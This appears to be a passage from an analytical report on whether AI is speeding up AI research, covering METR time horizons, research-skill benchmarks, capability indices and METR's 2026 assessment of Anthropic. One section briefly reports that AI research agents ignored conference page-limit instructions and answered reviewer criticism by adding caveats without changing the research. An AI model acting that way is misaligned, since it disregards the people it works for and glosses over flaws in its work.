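Greenblatt's doubts about the question still stand, but he underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's team put the actual figure in October at around two. That makes an uplift of four look less far-fetched than it did in April.

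Answers to a survey that METR (2026) published in May varied greatly with the wording of the question. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast, but when the same people were asked about the value of their work, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times. They also recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among different people. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier trial in mind, which suggests that at least some people lower their estimates once they know how wrong such estimates can be.

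The same month METR criticised a different Anthropic survey, from the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had used it to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the survey had 16 respondents and that Anthropic relied mainly on it because the model had already saturated most of the relevant tests. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but on other evidence. The March poll, which Anthropic used in June to argue that AI already did a great deal, was eight times larger. But it too asked people to imagine working without AI, and METR's trial had found people unreliable at this.

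### What would settle it

Anthropic could narrow the dispute with records it probably already has. Kwa suggests checking how its researchers now divide their time. σ is close to 1 if they still spend about half of it on code, and much lower if they spend hardly any. The company could also take a sample of functions from 2024, have Claude write them again and compare the lengths, which would directly measure how much wordier Claude's code is. It could also report how much of the code merged in early 2026 is still in use.

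Better surveys would help too. Greenblatt wants an outside group to survey employees who understand exactly which kind of uplift they are being asked about. He would rather hear from a few people who have thought about it than from a representative sample.

A trial would have to avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second one. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks that the experimenters choose. An AI company, whose staff get new models before the public does, could also give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest. The other teams would keep using the previous model, so nobody would have to work without AI. A few well-paid volunteers could go back to a 2024 model for a fortnight to connect the results to the old baseline. Every team would need the same experiment compute per person.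 Judges who didn't know which model a team had used would count the findings that were replicated and used in the next training run. If those findings rose about 2.8-fold while the amount of code rose eightfold, Kwa would be right. A rise of only a fifth would mean that Anthropic's extra code, like the extra code on GitHub, had produced little.

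## Whether tests of research skill show that AI could improve AI

Tests of skill avoid some of the problems with code counts and surveys, because every model gets the same task and nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. They show whether AI can do the work that a laboratory's progress depends on, though not whether the laboratory is progressing faster. That is why Clark relied on them for his forecast of AI that builds its own successor.

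### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model's own speed doesn't count. For most of 2026 METR used 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, each with a program that marks the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

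1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.
3. Each model attempts the tasks several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

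The curve has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

With *t* measured in minutes, a made-up model with α = 4.74 and β = 0.6 would have a horizon of about 240 minutes, or four hours. It would succeed on about 35% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of 48-minute tasks. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks.

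These are some of the values that Anthropic, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, report from METR's measurements:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
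| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about a working week |

Horizons used to double about every seven months. By June 2026 Anthropic put the recent pace at about four months, and Faisal, citing The Information, gives 3.6 months for METR's November update. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so horizons reached the top of her range more than a month before the end of the year.

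### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Few tasks in the set were still hard for Opus 4.6, so one lucky success can change the estimate a lot. Cotra adds that the longest tasks are also the most likely to rely on guesses of how long a human would take.

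Models have also reached or approached the limit of what other tests can measure. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. METR said that Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

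It published some in November. The full title of the METR update behind the newest values, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, but long tasks take a lot of skilled work to calibrate. Four timed attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and some of those attempts will fail.

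In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times would matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that differs between short and long tasks could change the growth rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the longest horizons would be underestimated and true growth would be faster than measured.

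Equal multiples on the scale aren't equal increases in difficulty either. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models, they found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The improvement from Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7 covered nearly all of this 2-to-30-minute range, so it was less impressive than it looks. The growth since then has been above that range, where length tracks difficulty fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

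In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes that METR's time horizons describe real work. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, and his ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

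The 80% level may exaggerate this gap. If 18% of the jobs that staff hand to an AI are impossible, perhaps because the request is too vague or the data don't exist, the made-up model above would have to succeed on nearly 98% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 48 minutes to about 3, with no change in skill, while its 50% horizon would drop only from four hours to about 2.4 hours. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections his critics raise. Even so, a factor of 33 is too big for a horizon of a week to mean a week of unsupervised work at a laboratory.

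### Research with a score to aim at

Most of METR's original tasks were general software work. Anthropic runs a test that is closer to AI research on every model it releases. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

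If the original code took 52 minutes, the person would cut that to 13 minutes and Mythos Preview to 1. That is a large improvement within a year, but the person's figure is what someone achieves in a working day, not a human limit. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Gains are far smaller where experts have already optimised the code. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

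Anthropic's automated safety researchers had more freedom. In April 2026 the company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by the fraction of a gap they closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

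The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

The agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, so the effort wasn't equal, though a company would care more about the cost, and $18,000 is cheap. More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents' method may work only on small models, or they may have fitted it too closely to the test setting. Either way, the 97% overstates how much of the real problem they solved. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule.

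In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) try to isolate one part of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Their benchmark has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on one high-end chip or 120 hours have passed.

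Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same coding agent. They paid the experts to read up on the field first, and at least two experts attempted each task. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline, which makes the baseline demanding. A model that reaches the expert's score in 20 chip-hours instead of 40 gets a multiplier of 2, because its choice of experiments saved as much time as a chip twice as fast would have.

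Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The best multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

The final scores, however, show no acceleration. The best models' results, measured against the experts' and ignoring how long they took, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching good results without a matching jump in how good the results are. This can happen because progress on a task usually slows towards the end of a run. If the expert spends the last 20 hours on tiny gains, a model that is only slightly better overall can pass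 the expert's final score halfway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by classifying 540 of the models' chosen solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. None contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained no inventions either. Of these, 20% were tuning of known recipes, 72% were combinations of known parts and 8% were modifications. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

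The experts were clearly better at deciding which results to trust. The strongest first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. Mistaking random variation for an improvement does little harm when a hidden test set corrects it at the end, but in real research it can lead a whole team to pursue an effect that doesn't exist.

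### Research without one

To test how well Claude models choose the next step in research, Anthropic picked 129 moments from work sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems with Claude's help. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

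Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone wrong, so a win rate above half doesn't show that the model is the better researcher. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. That result also makes it unlikely that the judge simply favours other Claude models.

A rough calculation combines the two results. If researchers go wrong at a fraction *d* of their decisions, a model that beats their choice at 64% of those decisions and 20% of the others beats it at 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) of all decisions. This reaches one half only when *d* is about 0.68, so replacing the choices of Anthropic's researchers with the model's would make things worse unless the researchers go wrong at about two decisions out of three. The model could still be very useful as a source of second opinions when a project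 is stuck.

Anthropic uses the test mainly to compare models with each other. The test has 129 moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The ability to judge whole research plans is harder to test because experts disagree about them. Anthropic describes a separate benchmark, TASTE, in which a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research and is scored against the choices of experienced researchers. It has 92 pairs of proposals, and other researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time. A model that scored above that might have excellent judgment or might have learned the preferences of the researchers who chose the answers. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the research would have worked.

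The most realistic test so far gave agents complete research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the two case studies that AI as Normal Technology described, used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and open access to the web, and had to write a paper fit for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

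Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 (reject) and the other got a 1 (strong reject). Twelve of the study's co-authors had made forecasts, and their median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

Engineering was not the problem. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven co-authors had expected them to get stuck in some unresolvable error, and they didn't. Their first hypotheses were also close to the ones the human authors had started with. What went wrong came afterwards:

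- **They gave up on good ideas too early.** The personas agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial data.
- **They didn't act on criticism.** An AI reviewer never accepted any draft and spotted many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.
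- **They left resources unused.** Each ended with more than half its model budget unspent, even though the paper fell short of the agent's own standard.
- **They ignored instructions.** Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The original researchers spent months on their questions, and the study didn't test what good researchers new to those questions would have produced in six days. Still, abandoning a promising idea after one weak test is a mistake whatever the deadline, and a lack of time can't explain why the agents finished early.

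Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned follow-ups with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 but hadn't run them when they published in August. Their conclusion therefore covers only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both have stronger successors.

Some newer evidence exists, though none of it repeats that test. METR's November update, which covers public models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real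 work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two named in the title, which rank highest on Epoch's capability index.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)* lets a coding agent choose its own research question. The agent produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence both for and against the agent's research ability.

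### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

Models do well in tests that come with a score and badly in most others, possibly because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning needs something to mark each attempt. A program can time a piece of code thousands of times a day, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Companies can train for any test that a program can mark, so scores may rise quickly while the ability to do open-ended research hardly changes. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that the acceleration may be less general than they suggest.

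Opus 4.8 is a better illustration than any trend, because it took both kinds of test. On *TasteVal* it had a multiplier of 0.84, almost level with the best experts. Given an open question and six days, it produced two papers that experts rejected outright. The most obvious difference between the tests is that *TasteVal* supplied the problem and the measure of success, whereas in the conference test the agent had to decide what would count as an answer. The tests also differed in other ways, including project length and scaffold.

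The best reply is that scores for judgement are rising too. Anthropic's next-step test is one example, but *TasteVal* has a stronger one. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the model couldn't see any scores and had to work out how well it was doing. Hiding the scores cut the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model's multiplier was therefore 8 times the older one's with scores and about 9.5 times without them. If companies were only teaching their models to chase visible scores, the newer model's advantage should have shrunk when the scores were hidden, but it didn't.

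With only four tasks, the margins of error are wide, and there was still a clear goal even if the models couldn't see it. Jaffe and Sherburn also don't test how well models choose problems, and say their results may overstate progress if that part of taste improves more slowly. In a LessWrong post on *TASTE*, the author doubts transfer for a different reason, arguing that models would probably be much stronger in general by now if getting better at one hard-to-verify test carried over well to others.

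Companies might also train AI on open-ended research by having AI reviewers mark it automatically, since the AI reviewers in the conference test found many of the same faults as the experts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers in the test were bad. A reviewer that rejects every paper would therefore have looked just as accurate.

AI can already do valuable AI research when given a well-defined problem and a trustworthy measure of success, and it does some of this work faster and far more cheaply than experts. The evidence doesn't show that it can supply the problem and the measure itself. How much this holds back a company depends on how much of its progress comes from well-defined problems. In its argument from incremental work, Anthropic assumes that much of it does, while Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

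### What would settle it

A larger version of the conference test that includes human researchers would help most. An independent group could collect 40 unpublished research questions and give each one to an agent running the newest model and to a small team of researchers who are new to the question. Both would get six days and the same compute for experiments. An editor would put all the papers into the same style, and experts would choose the better one in each pair without knowing who wrote it. Forty pairs would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, small enough to tell near-parity from a failure like Opus 4.8's. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether the models' open-ended research is improving as fast as *TasteVal*'s multipliers.

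Testing how well agents choose problems would take a separate experiment, which only a company with a lot of chips could run. Researchers and agents would get the same internal results, and each group would propose, say, twenty changes to how the company trains its models. The company would try all forty, first on small models and then on larger ones, and compare the gains. The objection about checkable tasks would be much weaker if the agents' proposals did as well as the researchers' on the larger models, but it would be right if the agents kept proposing changes that worked only on small ones.

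## Whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

A model's strong results on tests of research skill may not mean that its maker's next model will arrive any sooner. To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers have to score successive models and see how fast the scores rise. Two measurements of this kind came out in autumn 2026, and they seem to disagree. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research. Both used capability indices, so interpreting their results requires understanding how such an index works.

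### How an index puts many tests on one scale

No single benchmark covers more than a few years of progress, because old tests are too easy for new models and new tests are hopeless for old ones. An index gets round this with the help of models that have taken several tests, which reveal how hard the tests are compared with each other. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI maintains it, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. The central assumption is that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

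$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A program searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 on two tests. Model R takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, which makes the hard test 20 points more difficult. Model P takes only the easy test and scores 73%, so it is 5 points below R. Model Q takes only the hard test and scores 27%, so it is 5 points above R. Q is therefore 10 points ahead of P, although they took different tests.

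The method works badly when the tests are too easy for the models. Two models that are 20 and 25 points above the hard test's difficulty would score 98.2% and 99.3% on it, so a few faulty questions could reverse their order. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, reports that most benchmarks are already too easy for Mythos Preview and that few models and tests link the company's internal results to the public ones. In the example, R was the only link, so an error in either of its scores would have shifted Q relative to P.

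Even for public models, the uncertainty in a score is large compared with a year's progress. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared.

To estimate a speed-up, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits a line that may bend:

$$C(t) = c_0 + b\,t + (b' - b)\max(0,\, t - T)$$

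The slope is *b* before the date *T* and *b′* afterwards, and the speed-up is *b′*/*b*. Bends are easy to find in noisy data, so Epoch AI also fits other curves, such as a single straight line, and checks which best predicts scores left out of the fit.

The answer still depends on how one divides the data. Epoch AI found that scores rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among other models, a ratio of 2.3. In another analysis of the same index, it found that progress sped up by 90%, a ratio of 1.9, in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

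### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A deeper objection is that a point on a capability index, unlike a kilogram, isn't a fixed amount. Nobody can say whether going from 130 to 140 is as big an improvement as going from 150 to 160. If it isn't, it's unclear what it means for scores to rise twice as fast.

If the best model's time horizon rises from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 hours at half-yearly intervals, progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, but steady when measured in doublings. Steady gains on ECI correspond to exponential growth in time horizons, so anyone who measures progress in hours will conclude that AI was accelerating long before October 2025.

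An uneven scale could also produce a bend by itself. Suppose the same real improvement is worth 5 points below a score of 150 but 10 points above it. A company making constant progress would then appear to double its pace once its models passed 150.

But a flaw in the scale doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it would make every developer's line bend at the same score, whenever its models got there. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread kept since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by comparing developers on ordinary ECI. OpenAI's line roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when its models scored about 140, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, when the best models scored above 150. One flaw can't easily explain both bends, though it could exaggerate either.

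The safest reading of "twice as fast" is therefore that Anthropic's progress on this scale, which had followed a fairly straight line for a while, now follows one about twice as steep. That would be a real change, but it doesn't mean that the models are becoming more useful, or more dangerous, at twice the old rate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much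 AI was speeding the company up. But the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes, so it relied mostly on data the company supplied.

METR set out to answer two questions, whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. For the first, it compared the rise in AECI scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. These are its main results:

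| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in AECI scores, compared with the old rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of Anthropic's pace | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

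A rate of 1.9 means that in 12 months Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 23 months at the earlier pace. The 95% interval of 18 to 34 months covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give figures as low as 13 months, which would hardly count as an acceleration.

The 1.4 figure fits METR's conclusion least well. METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a comparison that includes the others could understate its progress. Only the first explanation would mean the speed-up is smaller than it seems, and the published data don't show which is right.

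METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish. The judgement is more credible because, as Mowshowitz points out, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and because Anthropic had reached a similar figure. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, but Brinsa reports that its private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's figure is weaker support than a second measurement would be, because METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data.

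METR measured only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. It also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

### One jump or a steeper line

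Anthropic's scores could also have risen because of a single unusually large step. The company's Mythos models are in a class above its earlier flagship, Opus. Anthropic's old trend was about 13.6 AECI points a year, and it estimated that the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Epoch AI found the model about seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks.

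One good model is little help in predicting what comes next. In the following made-up case, the old trend is 15 points a year. The company either gains 6 extra points once, early in the period, and then continues at the old rate, or speeds up to 1.9 times that rate.

| Months since the change | Gain on the old trend | Gain with one jump | Gain at 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
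| 12 | 15 | 21 | 28.5 |
| 24 | 30 | 36 | 57 |

After six months, the two explanations' predictions differ by less than one point, far less than the error in a single model's score. After a year, they differ by 7.5 points. This is roughly why opinions changed between spring and autumn. In April, Mythos Preview was a single high score, and the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, fell back to within about one point of the old line. By October, there were more models to compare.

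Most of the new evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of about 1.7 with an earlier model. Adding the unreleased models and other recent ones raised the estimate to about 1.9.

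However, a mixture of the two explanations fits the data well. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong comment thread, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One line jumped at Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. The figure was 1.69 if the steeper slope began ten weeks after Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old pace only recently.

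dprkay finds that recent models outside the Mythos class have been improving by about 35 points a year, even faster than Mythos models. If size were the only reason for the jump, models in the smaller Opus class should have stayed on the old line, as Opus 4.7 did. One possible reason for their faster progress is distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Distillation could help Opus catch up with Mythos, but the extra speed would end once the gap had closed. dprkay thinks distillation is only part of the explanation, because the newest Opus models are already close to the Mythos line.

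The claim that Anthropic made one jump and then returned to its old pace looks wrong, unless the unreleased models' scores are very inaccurate. We don't yet know whether the underlying speed-up is nearer 1.6 or 1.9, or how long it will last.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Google DeepMind published with the new model in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some components of the work but people remained involved. The company had combined 92 benchmarks into an index, scored 123 models on it and found a steady rise of about 0.1 points a month. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google DeepMind credited this to more compute and to organisational investment.

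The two companies use different units, so the 0.1 points can't be compared with the roughly 15 points a year on AECI, but the shapes of their trends can. Google's trend is a straight line, and Anthropic's bends.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because METR and Google DeepMind asked slightly different questions. METR first measured how fast the models were improving, whatever the reason, and then asked how much of the change was due to AI. Google DeepMind asked whether AI had sped up its research. If a company trains an unusually good model by spending more on it, the model's score will be above the trend even though AI hasn't sped anything up. If Argon is such a model, it would count towards an acceleration on METR's first question but not on its second.

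Google also had little recent evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) calls Argon Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in over seven months. A collection of 123 models gives a firm estimate of the long-run trend but little evidence about the last few months. If Google's pace had doubled three months before Argon was finished, Argon would have scored only about 0.3 points higher, and one model's score can't establish a difference that small. Google was in much the same position in October as Anthropic had been in April, with one high score that could be a single jump or the start of a steeper trend.

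Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Argon 53 on its index, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model above the Flash class had scored 30. That is a big step, but some of it was probably Google catching up with competitors. Todd raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had been behind on ECI before.

The difference between the two companies may also be real. Anthropic's staff could have started to rely on strong research agents earlier, or its training methods may have had more room for improvement. Google DeepMind's finding is good evidence that the company had not been going through a large acceleration for a year or more, and it counts against the idea that every frontier laboratory has been moving at double speed since late 2025. It is much weaker evidence about autumn 2026, and in November the laboratory's head credited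 self-improvement with some of its gains.

### What could have caused a doubling

A company's inputs were already growing before October 2025, so the old trend includes the effect of that growth. More chips or staff can explain an acceleration only if their numbers grew faster than before.

By Greenblatt's rule, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress without any change in training compute. More labour could achieve this alone with the 5.3-fold uplift he implies. If the change came from experiment compute alone, that compute would have to be about 7.7 times as high as under the old trend, since 2.5^(1/0.45) ≈ 7.7. These figures are rough, but an ordinary increase in either input alone would not be enough.

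**Training compute.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also assumes that compute growth has not sped up. There could still have been a one-off increase in compute. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months. dprkay wonders whether METR's statement covers only the steeper slope and not the jump.

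**Experiment compute.** METR's conclusion about training runs doesn't cover the chips that researchers use to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers these chips a likely driver of the acceleration. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later became less comfortable with them. Under Greenblatt's rule, experiment compute 1.8 times above its old trend would explain a fifth of a doubling, which is the whole share that METR leaves for causes other than AI. That isn't implausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but outsiders can't check it.

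**Hiring.** Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 50% to 100% a year. If that number had been growing by 50% a year and then doubled in the past year, Anthropic would have a third more researchers than on the old trend, which would raise the overall pace by only about 11%. Hiring could have mattered more if the new researchers were exceptionally good, as dprkay points out, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

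**Reinforcement learning** is the strongest alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for the speed-up. nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same amount, about a year apart. Most people attribute OpenAI's speed-up to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to have caused it. The simplest explanation would be that Anthropic began using the same method later. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, it's a coincidence that both companies roughly doubled their pace.

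Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, well before its line bent. nostalgebraist's account therefore works only if the company didn't use the method on a large scale until late 2025. It also has to explain why the faster pace lasted. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, so this isn't a fatal problem, but the easy gains should run out eventually. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes up so much of Anthropic's training compute that its share can't double again.

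### How much of it is AI

METR's figure of 80% refers to the current acceleration. METR doesn't claim that AI started the acceleration, and thinks other factors probably influenced the first phase, in late 2025. The order of events supports this. A model's score depends on the research that went into it, so the finished Mythos Preview can't have contributed to its own score. The models of late 2025 came from research that people did with the much weaker assistants of early and mid-2025. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's above-trend score to human research advances.

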